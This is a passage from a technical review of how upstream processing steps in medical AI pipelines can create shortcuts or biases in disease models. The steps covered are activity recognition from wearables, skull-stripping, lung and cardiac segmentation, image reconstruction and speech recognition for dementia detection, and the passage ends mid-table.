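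Age and sex are unlikely to explain the loss of arm swing. In Chan and colleagues' data, older people and men spent a slightly higher share of their walking with a swinging arm, so the future patients should have had a higher share than the controls. Instead, their share was lower (86.8% compared with 90.7%). The labels may therefore be wrong for patients and still carry a real disease signal. However, a disease model that relies on "texting" as a sign of Parkinson's disease could fail if healthy people's phone habits differ from those of 2013 to 2015, when the sensor data were collected.

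The arm labels also affect the walking speeds, because Watch Walk estimates speed only from windows it labels as walking with arm swing. If a patient's arm swings only on good days, most of the speed estimates will come from those days, which could hide some of the slowing.

### Reusing the classifier's weights

Developers can also reuse the activity network itself instead of its labels. In *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis*, Creagh, Lipsmeier and colleagues (2021) did this for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the brain and spinal cord that often impairs walking. They trained a network to recognise activities in public smartphone and smartwatch data, then retrained part of it to detect MS from a two-minute walk with a smartphone. The retrained network distinguished 52 people with mild MS from 24 healthy controls with 78%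 accuracy, compared with 66% for a network trained only on data from the MS study. The activity network could not separate the two groups without retraining.

Sex is a possible shortcut here, because 18 of the 24 controls were men and 36 of the 52 people with mild MS were women. A rule that assigned every woman to the MS group and every man to the control group would be right 71% of the time, more often than the network without pretraining. Pretraining may have helped the network detect MS, sex or both. The comparison between mild and moderate MS is more convincing, since about a third of each group were men. Accuracy there rose from 82% to as much as 92%. The groups also walked at clearly different speeds, with moderately affected people taking 7.9 seconds on average to walk 25 feet and mildly affected people taking 5.3.

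Movement data can reveal sex almost perfectly. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes Sensori, a network trained without activity labels on about 500,000 days of wrist movement data from Britain and China. Sensori learned to fill in hidden parts of a day and to produce similar outputs for different days from the same person. The second task encourages the network to encode any lasting characteristic, including sex, age, habits and chronic disease. Sensori turns each day into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that other models can use as input.

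A linear model identified sex from these embeddings with an AUROC of 0.996 in UK Biobank participants who were not in Sensori's training data. Age estimates correlated with true age at 0.84. The mean and standard deviation of acceleration identified sex with an AUROC of no more than 0.64 in any of the four populations studied. A developer who replaces simple activity summaries with such an embedding gives the disease model much more information about who the person is.

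Wang and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by measuring what the embeddings added to a model that already included age, sex, body mass index, ethnic background, smoking and drinking. After they retrained Sensori on disease labels, adding its embeddings raised the AUROC by 0.223 for existing Parkinson's disease and by 0.242 for existing MS, in participants from parts of Britain not used in training. Age and sex probably explain little of these gains, but treatment effects or changes in routine after diagnosis could contribute.

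Treatment is less likely to explain predictions of future disease. For Parkinson's diagnoses made between six months and six years after the recording, the embeddings raised the concordance index by 0.172. This index resembles the AUROC but accounts for when each diagnosis occurs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may already have had undiagnosed Parkinson's at the time of the recording.

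### Error rates in patients and healthy people

Albert and colleagues tested activity recognition in 18 healthy people and eight people with Parkinson's disease. A classifier trained on the patients was 92.2% accurate on other clips from the same patients, while one trained on the healthy people was 60.3% accurate on the patients' clips. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training on healthy people, because only the first classifier was tested on people it was trained on. When tested on patients left out of training, the patient-trained classifier was 75.1% accurate. About 17 points of the 32-point gap therefore come from testing on new people, and 15 from training on healthy ones.

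Albert and colleagues consider it fairer to compare this 75.1% with the 86.0% for new healthy people. Patients were harder to classify even when the classifier was trained on other patients, although its training data also came from fewer than half as many people.

The classifier trained on healthy people recognised 60% of the patients' walking clips and labelled 17% as sitting. With training on other patients, it recognised 83% and labelled less than 1% as sitting. If a disease model used minutes of sitting and walking as inputs, training the classifier on healthy people instead of patients could by itself make the same patients look much less active.

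Some of the loss must have other causes. The classifier trained on healthy people recognised 96% of the healthy group's clips of a phone lying on a table, but only 61% of the patients' clips. Parkinson's disease cannot affect a phone that nobody is carrying, so the recordings must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the phones lay. Age may also have contributed, since the patients were about 67 on average and 13 of the 18 healthy people were about 25.

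Davidashvilly, Cardei and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for wearable sensor-based activity recognition in Parkinson’s disease*, show how much equipment can affect accuracy. They trained networks on public recordings of healthy young people and tested them on recordings of a second healthy group. The simplest network was 3% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 48% when the second group's sensor axes were turned to match the first, and to 87% when the network was also trained on artificially varied copies of the data. A researcher who had compared only the first group with patients could have blamed a similar failure on disease.

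Transfer to 14 people with Parkinson's disease remained difficult after Davidashvilly and colleagues had aligned the axes. The F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses an activity or detects one that isn't there, was 2.9% without further corrections, 33.7% with varied training data and 49.8% with domain adaptation, which trains the network to rely on features common to both groups. Their best accuracy, 73%, is not comparable with the 60% of Albert and colleagues, because they scored each activity separately as present or absent and the 73% therefore includes many correct answers of "absent".

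The patients also wore their sensors on the side of the body most affected by the disease, a placement rule that can't apply to healthy people. Williamson and colleagues cite a home study by Evers and colleagues in which walking data separated patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.75 on the most affected wrist and 0.49 on the least affected one. Sensor placement can therefore change both the activity labels and the apparent strength of the disease signal.

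### Walking detection in six groups

The research consortium Mobilise-D has run larger tests under everyday conditions. Participants went about their lives for two and a half hours while foot sensors and pressure-sensitive insoles recorded when they actually walked. Kluge, Brand and colleagues (2024) used these recordings in *Real-World Gait Detection Using a Wrist-Worn Inertial Sensor* to test ten walking detectors on wrist data from 83 people. They tuned most of the detectors on 11 healthy adults with an average age of 30.

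The best detector found 55% of the walking done by people recovering from a hip fracture and up to 81% in the other groups. Its average error in total walking time was 32.7% after a hip fracture and 8.9% in healthy older adults. It also missed more walking in people who used a rollator, a walking frame or two crutches, all of which restrict arm movement. A disease model that receives only "minutes walked" cannot distinguish a person who has started using a rollator from one who has started walking less.

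Parkinson's disease seems to cause smaller errors when developers use suitable data. The review *IMU-based gait analysis methods* (2026) describes a neural network for wrist data from 30 older adults, 18 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The network detected walking with an AUROC of 0.89 in the patients and 0.94 in the others. *Assessing real-world gait with digital technology?* (Micó-Amigo, Bonci and colleagues, 2023) found almost no disadvantage for people with Parkinson's disease when the sensor was on the lower back, where arm swing matters less. The researchers had also used earlier data from older adults and patients to help choose their algorithms. The table gives the group averages for one of the three detectors tested in the study.

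| Group | Share of walking detected | True walking time (minutes) | Detected walking time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 84% | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Parkinson's disease | 86% | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 92% | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 85% | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Heart failure | 85% | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| Hip fracture | 71% | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The walking total for the hip-fracture group is nearly right even though the detector missed 29% of the walking, because false detections added about as much as it missed. A disease model that used only the total might do well, but one that measured the style of walking would receive many segments that contained no walking.

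The people with MS walked 8.7 minutes less than the healthy group, but the detector's errors reduced the measured difference to 4.3 minutes. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the averages come from 20 or fewer people per group and the errors varied widely between individuals. The averages still show that errors that differ between groups can weaken a predictor as well as create one.

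Micó-Amigo and colleagues recommend choosing the walking detector to suit the patient group. This makes sense for monitoring people whose diagnosis is known, but in a system meant to make the diagnosis, the choice of detector would reveal it. One stride-length algorithm they tested also adjusts for diagnosis, multiplying its estimate by 4.99 for most groups and by 4.587 for people with MS. The same movement therefore produces a stride estimate about 8% shorter if the person has an MS diagnosis. A disease model trained on such estimates could detect the correction factor, and nobody would know which factor to use for an undiagnosed patient.

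### Activity mix as a cue

A classifier that made no errors could still pass on a shortcut, because patients and controls may spend their time differently for reasons unrelated to the disease. Retired people spend their days differently from people who work, and hospital patients have fewer places to walk to.

The problem can arise even when researchers compare patients with themselves. In *Rapid Dynamic Naturalistic Monitoring of Bradykinesia in Parkinson's Disease*, Habets, Herff and colleagues (2021) tried to detect bradykinesia, the slowness of movement that Parkinson's medication relieves, by recording 20 patients at home for about an hour before their first medication of the day and about an hour once it had taken full effect. The patients were free to do what they liked. Using 103 features of each minute of wrist data, the models distinguished the two states with an average AUROC of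 0.70.

The unmedicated hour always came first, so any habitual difference between early and later activities could have helped the models. Habets and colleagues tried filtering out minutes with little movement, which left about 45 minutes per session. They acknowledge that this only partly solved the problem, since the remaining minutes could still contain different activities.

A made-up example shows why such a filter is not enough. Suppose that a patient spends the first hour walking for 10 minutes, washing up for 20 and sitting for 30. In the second hour the patient walks for 25 minutes, washes up for 20 and sits for 15. The medication does not change how the patient performs any of these activities. A model that takes walking as a sign of medication has this AUROC:

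0.5 + 0.5 × (25/60 − 10/60) = 0.63.

Without the sitting, the first hour has 10 minutes of walking out of 30, and the second has 25 out of 45. The AUROC is then 0.61, almost as high as before. To remove the cue, researchers would have to compare walking only with walking and washing up only with washing up, which requires an accurate activity classifier.

If the patient walked more because the medication made walking easier, the change would be a real effect of treatment, but it would not measure slowness of movement. In the study by Habets and colleagues, of four features averaged over the whole session, only the coefficient of variation of acceleration (its spread relative to its mean) changed significantly after medication. The filter used the same quantity to separate active from inactive minutes, so its rise could mean that patients moved more freely or that they spent fewer minutes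 sitting still.

The models also did not work significantly better in patients whose bradykinesia improved more. Habets and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could suit people with mild symptoms. One would also expect this result if the models relied partly on activity mix, though a study of 20 patients could easily miss a moderate relationship.

### From classifier error to disease prediction

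Researchers have separately measured the error rates of activity classifiers in patients and the AUROCs of disease models that use the classifiers' output, but no study appears to have measured how much of a disease model's performance comes from the classifier's errors.

Megaritis, Alcock and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an Algorithmic Pipeline for Wrist-Worn Devices to Estimate Walking Speed*, followed errors through several stages, ending with the estimate of walking speed. They studied 45 people aged 65 to 90 who had at least two long-term conditions, and compared the wrist data with a laboratory camera system. Each stage received the previous stage's actual output, including its mistakes. The first stage found 90% of the walking, the next found about 77% of the moments when a foot touched the ground, and the final estimates of walking speed were off by 0.13 metres per second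 on average.

That error is about three times the difference in usual walking speed that Pelicioni and colleagues found between controls and people close to a Parkinson's diagnosis, using a different algorithm. Averaging over a week of walking and a large group of people largely cancels out random errors, but not errors that are consistently larger in one direction for patients. The study had no healthy group in which to look for such errors.

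Megaritis and colleagues also found that the accuracy of one stage was a poor guide to the result of the next. Two methods of detecting footfalls performed equally well overall, but one led to clearly worse estimates of steps per minute. Creagh and colleagues compared two pretrained activity networks, one 91% accurate and the other 62%. After retraining, the networks detected mild MS with 78% and 76% accuracy, respectively. Measuring the activity classifier's error rate therefore does not replace testing the complete pipeline.

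Raykov and colleagues came closest to such a test, in work that Williamson and colleagues describe. They used walking segments from home recordings to predict whether Parkinson's patients had taken their medication. Selecting the segments automatically gave about the same accuracy as selecting them from video annotations. The selection errors may have made little difference, or they may have removed some useful information while adding some of their own. Because the study predicted medication state, it does not show what happens when errors differ between patients and healthy controls. To find out, researchers would need to train and test the disease model on video-labelled recordings of both groups, once with the true activity labels and once with the classifier's.

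## What happens when medical images are segmented, stripped or reconstructed first?

Imaging pipelines often alter an image before the disease model receives it. Segmentation assigns each point in an image to a structure, such as the heart or a lung. Other software can then measure the structure or erase everything around it. Skull-stripping erases the skull, scalp and eyes from a head scan, leaving the brain. Reconstruction turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image, and newer systems use neural networks to clean up or complete images from fast or low-dose scans.

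Researchers can train the same disease model on the same scans with and without segmentation, stripping or reconstruction. The studies of activity classifiers lack this comparison.

### Skull-stripping and Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue, and MRI scans show the loss as shrinkage, or atrophy. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated which parts of a scan a neural network uses to detect the disease. They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large multi-centre study, and matched the two groups on age and sex. No person's scans appeared in both the training and test data.

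Software made the "aligned" scans by warping every scan to fit a standard brain and adjusting its brightness. To make the stripped scans, a second program outlined the brain and deleted the rest. The researchers then made three black-and-white copies of each kind, using thresholds of 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. Points brighter than the threshold became white, and the rest became black. This removes the shades that distinguish grey matter from white matter but keeps the shapes. At the higher thresholds, the shapes include the fluid-filled ventricles and the surroundings of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

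Tinauer and colleagues trained a small network up to 30 times on each of the eight versions. Its average accuracy was 71.1% on aligned scans and 81.6% on stripped scans. Accuracy was still 81.6% when the stripped scans were turned black and white at the highest threshold, so the network hardly needed the shades of grey. In relevance maps of the stripped scans, the points that contributed most to a prediction lay mostly along the outline of the brain. They conclude that stripping creates an artificial edge, which leads the network to rely on the brain's shape and volume instead of changes in its tissue, and they call this a shortcut.

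The paper's supplement reports a further test of the ADNI-trained networks on 759 scans from the researchers' own centre in Graz, Austria. Accuracy was 72.3% on aligned scans and 72.9% on stripped ones, so the gain from stripping was 0.6 percentage points, down from 10.5. The table gives the AUROC for all eight versions.

| Version of the scan | ADNI, aligned | ADNI, stripped | Graz, aligned | Graz, stripped |
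|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Tinauer and colleagues found a possible reason for the lost gain. After stripping, brain volumes in the Graz data were systematically offset from those in ADNI, although the software was the same. The aligned scans had no such offset. A network that relied on the brain volumes typical of patients in ADNI would then use the wrong reference for the Graz scans.

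Skull stripping cannot explain all the losses in Graz, because the AUROC for aligned scans binarized at a 27.5% threshold also fell, from 0.73 to 0.53. The Graz patients came from a dementia registry and the controls from a separate stroke prevention study, so any difference in how the two groups were scanned could have raised or lowered the scores.

### Shrinkage or an artefact of processing

The brain's outline also reflects atrophy, which is a sign of disease even if a network detects it from a crude edge. Tinauer and colleagues describe brain volume as a widely used marker of the disease, and they chose their thresholds to preserve atrophy. They acknowledge that warping each scan to a standard brain reduces differences in size but does not fully correct for shrinkage. A network that uses volume and ignores tissue texture may miss useful information without taking a shortcut.

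Their own results give this objection some support. Aligned scans converted to black and white at the highest threshold reached 78.0% accuracy with the skull still in place. Sharpening the contrast of the anatomy produced about two thirds of the gain from stripping, without creating an artificial brain outline. Stripping may make atrophy more available to the network, in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. However, the relevance maps for one cluster of these unstripped scans also highlighted parts of the skull, so some of the 78.0% accuracy may come from the skull rather than the brain.

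The outline would be a shortcut if the stripping software made different errors in patients and controls for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the hospital's scanner. Tinauer and colleagues did not match patients and controls by hospital. In the pool of scans they selected from, one site had contributed only controls (76 scans) and another only patients (40 scans).

Errors in brain outlines are common enough to make this plausible. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* compares automatic outlines with hand-drawn ones and finds that BET, a widely used program, tends to leave tissue in front of the brainstem. Tinauer and colleagues outlined the brain with software built on BET. However, the published error maps average over healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, so they cannot show whether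 the errors differ between those groups.

Higher accuracy after stripping does not settle the question either. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that stripping raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0% with MRI and from 82.0% to 85.8% with PET, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer. The paper attributes the gain to removing irrelevant features, but Tinauer and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation for a similar result.

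There is good evidence that these networks rely on shape and that stripping makes shape more prominent, but the evidence on whether the shape differences are artefacts is much weaker. Researchers could test this by retraining the network on hand-drawn outlines. If the gain in accuracy remained, errors in the automatic outlines could not be its main cause.

### Lung outlines and the source of an X-ray

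Erasing the background can also remove shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined public collections of chest X-rays, often taking COVID-19 cases from one and healthy cases from another. A model could then score well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tested whether segmenting the lungs first would prevent this.

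The researchers assembled 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. One collection, started by Joseph Cohen, supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images. Another, from a pneumonia challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), supplied 1,000 of the 1,016 normal images and 1,000 of the 1,159 showing other kinds of pneumonia. A segmentation network outlined the lungs, and its outlines overlapped almost perfectly with the reference outlines. The researchers then erased everything outside the lung outlines and cropped each image.

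Three types of network then classified images by source. Averaged over the Cohen and RSNA collections, the best F1 score was 0.93 with full images and 0.78 with segmented ones. Random guessing in proportion to the size of each collection would score about 0.47, so segmentation removed only part of the information about the source.

The remaining 0.78 is hard to interpret because source and diagnosis overlap so much. A model that detected COVID-19 perfectly and nothing else could label every COVID-19 image "Cohen" and every other image "RSNA", and its average F1 score for the source would be about 0.87. The networks could therefore have identified many sources from signs of disease in the lungs, without any trace of the scanner. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their data make the two effects hard to separate.

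Segmentation also lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19, from 0.94 to 0.83, while scores for normal lungs barely changed. This may be because segmentation removed printed text that the networks had relied on. Relevance maps showed that networks given full images often focused on the upper corners, where machines print labels such as "AP Portable". Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so this label reflects a decision about the patient's care. Some of the drop could also be due to the outlines cutting away useful parts of the image.

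In a harder test, Teixeira and colleagues trained on COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection and tested on COVID-19 images from other collections, then did the reverse. With segmented images, the best average F1 score was 0.74 and the AUROC was 0.9. They take this as evidence that the model was detecting the disease and not the source. But most of the images without COVID-19 came from the RSNA collection in both training and testing, so a model that labeled every image from outside RSNA as COVID-19 would have scored 0.84 or 0.90, depending on the direction of the test. They also did not repeat this test with full images, so it does not show whether segmentation helped.

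Segmentation seems to harm performance less when the images come from one medical centre. In *Analysing the effectiveness of a generative model for semi-supervised medical image segmentation*, Rosnati, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) compared disease models trained on full X-rays with models trained on X-rays masked by three segmentation networks. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection.

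| Input to the disease model | Lung opacity | Fluid around the lungs | Fluid in the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.701 | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| Lungs outlined by a generative network | 0.679 | 0.822 | 0.781 |
| Lungs outlined by a standard supervised network | 0.674 | 0.820 | 0.778 |
| Lungs outlined by an adversarially trained network | 0.666 | 0.789 | 0.772 |

The full images gave the highest AUROC for all three findings. Rosnati and colleagues suggest that the outlines were imperfect or that areas outside the lungs matter for the diagnosis. Those areas could contain disease signal, shortcuts or both. As with walking detectors, the accuracy of the upstream stage was a poor guide to the final result. The standard network drew more accurate outlines than the generative one on two of three test collections with reference outlines, but led to slightly worse disease predictions. Its outlines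 were often ragged and sometimes left out dense parts of the lung, which may contain information a disease model needs.

### Heart measurements that are less accurate for some groups

A pipeline can also pass on only the measurements that software takes from an outline. Cardiac MRI films the beating heart, and a segmentation network outlines its chambers when they are fullest and when they have contracted. The volumes give the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

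ejection fraction = (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume.

In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on 4,410 UK Biobank participants, 81% of them White, and tested it on another 1,250. They measured quality with the Dice score, which is 100% when the automatic outline matches the manual one exactly and 0% when the two do not overlap. They also calculated the average size of the errors in the resulting measurements. The table shows the four largest groups.

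| Group | People tested | Average Dice score | Error in ejection fraction (percentage points) | Error in left ventricular mass (grams per m² of body surface) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,025 | 92.4% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Asian | 83 | 88.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Black | 47 | 86.0% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Mixed | 34 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The errors in ejection fraction were larger in the minority groups, but the errors in heart muscle mass were smaller, so a lower Dice score doesn't mean that every measurement is worse. Measurement errors can also differ between groups with the same Dice score. Women and men both averaged about 91.3%, but the error in ejection fraction was 2.9 points for women and 2.1 for men.

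The effect on a disease model depends on the direction of the errors, which these averages do not show. Errors that consistently made one group's hearts appear stronger or weaker could create a shortcut if that group were more common among the patients, as the walking detector's errors did earlier. Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested only people without known heart disease, so their results cannot show how the errors would affect a diagnosis.

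Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, looked for the cause in 218 Black and 218 White participants matched on age and sex. They trained networks to predict race from different versions of the data:

- Full images gave 96% accuracy.
- Images with the heart blurred gave 91%.
- Images cropped tightly around the heart gave 55%, close to chance.
- Manual outlines of the heart, without the image, gave 74%.

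Most of the information about race therefore lay outside the heart. The relevance maps highlighted areas such as the fat under the skin, as well as image artefacts. A simple classifier could also identify race with 95% accuracy from the segmentation network's internal features, whatever the racial mix of the training data. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) interprets these findings as evidence that a segmentation model uses background fat to help outline the heart. This is a reasonable reading, since training on cropped images reduced the gap in segmentation quality between Black and White participants. It did not close the gap, so some of the gap must have another cause.

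The manual outlines also show that segmentation preserves some information about race. They revealed more about race than the cropped images did, perhaps because an outline makes the heart's shape easier to use, or because cropping removes the heart's position in the frame. A disease model given only an outline could still use this information.

Lee and colleagues also found an apparent confounder. Among Black participants, scan year predicted segmentation quality better than any other variable, and by chance the White participants had been scanned in earlier years on average. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the bias was unchanged in a repeat that also matched participants on scan year.

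The size of demographic bias in segmentation varies between datasets and anatomical structures. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* applies networks trained on UK Biobank to an outside dataset. The median Dice score for the blood inside the left ventricle was 94.0% for White people and 93.1% for Black people. For the surrounding muscle, the scores were 81.7% and 80.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) cites a study that found sex and race bias in only some of 78 brain structures. A disease model that uses regional brain volumes might therefore receive biased volumes for some regions but not others.

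Without manual outlines, bias is much harder to measure. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) describes CineMA, a pretrained network that estimates ejection fraction. The researchers had no reference measurements for this test, so they assumed that a fair model would place people from every ethnic group above a given ejection fraction equally often. The ratio between groups was 0.85 to 0.97, where 1 means equal rates, and it was always closer to 1 than with UK Biobank's existing automated values. The assumption is doubtful because equal rates could mask a real difference between groups. In the manual measurements of Puyol-Antón and colleagues, the average ejection fraction was 59% in White participants and between 63% and 66% in the other groups.

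### Reconstructed images and existing diagnostic models

Reconstruction networks learn from pairs of poor and good images, and they fill gaps with patterns from their training data. If those patterns fit one group's anatomy less well than another's, the reconstructed images could mislead a diagnostic model more often for that group. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction and diagnosis together in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*.

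Researchers simulated low-dose X-rays from CheXpert images and also simulated accelerated MRI scans of 501 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. A standard U-Net, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model each reconstructed the images. The researchers then used diagnostic models trained on the original images to detect 12 findings in the X-rays, and to classify and outline the tumours in the MRI scans.

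Overall performance was stable, with an average AUROC for the X-rays of 0.85 on the originals and 0.83 to 0.84 on reconstructions from the noisiest images. The usual measure of image quality fell by 9% for X-rays and 26% for MRI as the noise increased, so it was a poor guide to diagnostic performance. Performance fell more for some difficult findings. With the adversarial network, the AUROC for the category of less common abnormalities of the lung's lining fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

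To measure fairness, Wohlrapp and colleagues compared how often the model flagged people who had a finding, and how often it flagged people who did not. They took the largest gap between groups in either rate. With three reconstruction methods and 12 findings, there were 36 comparisons for each characteristic in the X-ray data:

| Characteristic | Average gap with original images | Significant changes | Gap grew | Gap shrank |
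|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.05 | 8 of 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Age | 0.17 | 12 of 36 | 4 | 8 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0 of 36 | 0 | 0 |

The average gaps in the table also include the MRI classification tasks. At the study's 5% significance level, we would expect about two of 36 comparisons to be significant by chance, so the counts for sex and age probably reflect real changes. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they involve the same patients.

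There were no significant changes in the MRI data, in either classification or segmentation, but the test set contained only about 100 people, so this is weak evidence that reconstruction is harmless there. The result for race is also uncertain because some groups were very small (176 of about 56,800 patients in the X-ray data were American Indian or Alaska Native), and some changes became significant when the researchers merged the smallest groups.

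Most of the unfairness came from the diagnostic models themselves. Across all tasks, reconstruction increased the gap between the sexes by a median of 24%, but the original gap was small, so the increase was roughly one percentage point. A few changes were closer to five points, which would affect many people if hospitals used the system widely. Wohlrapp and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences between women and men may explain why sex was the characteristic most affected.

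The models in this experiment were trained on original images, so the results do not show what a disease model would learn from reconstructed ones. The researchers also degraded and reconstructed everyone's images in the same way, so the experiment would not have detected a shortcut caused by reconstructing some groups' images more often than others'. In a real study, one hospital might supply most of the patients and use a reconstruction network, while another supplies most of the controls and does not use one. The disease model could then learn to recognise the traces the network leaves in the images.

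## Do speech-recognition errors help dementia detectors for the right reason?

People with Alzheimer's disease may pause more, repeat themselves and struggle to find words, so researchers try to detect the disease from short recordings of their speech. In the most common test, a person describes the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing of a kitchen in which children steal cookies while a sink overflows.

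Typing out such a recording takes about four minutes for every minute of audio, according to *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data*. Automatic systems therefore use a speech recogniser, which gives this pipeline:

recording → automatic transcript → language features → diagnosis.

The features may be simple measures, such as the number of words or the share of words that are "ums", or they may be an embedding from BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text. A classifier then predicts the diagnosis from the features, without the audio.

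The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate, which compares its output with a transcript made by a person:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript.

Suppose someone says "the boy is uh reaching for the cookie jar" and the recogniser produces "the boy is reaching for a cookie jar". It has deleted "uh" and substituted "a" for "the", so the word error rate is 2/9, or 22%. The rate can exceed 100% because recognisers sometimes insert words that nobody said.

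This measure weights all words equally, but they may not matter equally for a diagnosis. Dropping "uh" from a transcript removes a sign of hesitation, while dropping "cookie" makes the speaker seem vague. *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper leaves out most instances of "uh" and "um" and sometimes outputs nothing when a person with dementia speaks quietly.

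A transcript full of errors can predict a disease better than a correct one. A correct transcript leaves out most of what the voice sounded like, but errors can preserve some of that information, for example when a mumbled word is transcribed as a different word. Background noise can also cause such errors.

### Error rates in patients and healthy people

Recognisers usually make more errors with patients than with controls. Barberis, De Clercq and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, studied aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They recorded all participants describing a picture at home, using the same type of microphone. A Dutch recogniser had a word error rate of 24.5% for 45 people with aphasia and 12.0% for 29 controls. Whisper's rates were 38.4% and 25.0%.

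The Dutch recogniser's error rates are probably too low, because the annotators corrected its output instead of transcribing from scratch. The researchers had also fine-tuned it on healthy older people, which may have favoured the controls. Neither problem applies to Whisper, which showed about as large a gap between the groups. People with more severe aphasia also had higher error rates, which is what we would expect if the disorder caused many of the errors.

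Three studies allow similar comparisons for dementia:

- Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, recorded 208 people at nine German memory clinics, using the same iPad model everywhere. The average age was 69.0 among controls and 71.7 among people with dementia.
- Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older Americans who read the same commands to Amazon's voice assistant.
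- Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, studied 158 patients of a single clinic, some of whom turned out to have no cognitive impairment.

The table gives Whisper's average word error rates. Mild impairment means a measurable decline that falls short of dementia.

| Task | Source | No impairment | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
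| Reading a story aloud | Braun and colleagues, 2026 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | Braun and colleagues, 2026 | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Naming animals | Braun and colleagues, 2026 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 18.9% |
| Reading voice commands | Cohn and colleagues | 12% | 14% | 32% |
| Saying letters at speed | Braun and colleagues, 2025 | 105% | 53% | 63% |

Everyone had the same text in the two reading tasks, so patients' word choice cannot explain the gap in error rates. Age alone cannot explain it either. After Cohn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, education and experience with voice assistants, the error rate was still about 14 percentage points higher in people with dementia than in those without impairment.

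Errors were more common when speech was quiet or its loudness varied from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Illness can cause both, but a distant microphone can also make a recording quiet, and these participants took part remotely.

In the letter test, Whisper's error rate was by far the highest for people without impairment. They said the letters quickly, and Whisper filled the transcripts with repetitions they had not spoken. People with greater impairment paused between letters, which made recognition easier. A detector that had learned from picture descriptions to treat recognition errors as a sign of dementia would wrongly rate the unimpaired people as the most likely to have it.

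### Detection with imperfect transcripts

Early studies found that recognition errors made detection worse. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, reported an accuracy of 80.2% with manual transcripts and 75.0% with automatic ones. They also added random errors to the manual transcripts. Deleting 40% of the words lowered the F1 score by more than 10%, while substitutions at the same rate lowered it by 6.3% and insertions by 2.8%. Random errors therefore do not help, and any benefit would have to come from errors that differ between people with and without dementia.

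Earlier work had hinted that recognition errors could help dementia detectors. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019) describes one study in which accuracy fell from over 90% to 79% with automatic transcripts, but suggests that poor recognition of patients' speech may have helped some features in another study. *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* summarises work by Weiner and colleagues, who found that transcription quality could help detect dementia by itself.

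In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined individual predictions. They used ADReSS, a set of 156 Cookie Theft recordings from patients and controls matched for age and sex. They trained a classifier on BERT embeddings of 108 manual transcripts, then tested it on the other 48 people, once with manual transcripts and once with automatic ones that had a word error rate of 33.9%.

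| Transcripts used in the test | Patients detected (of 24) | Controls wrongly flagged (of 24) | Correct predictions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| Automatic | 23 | 5 | 42 |

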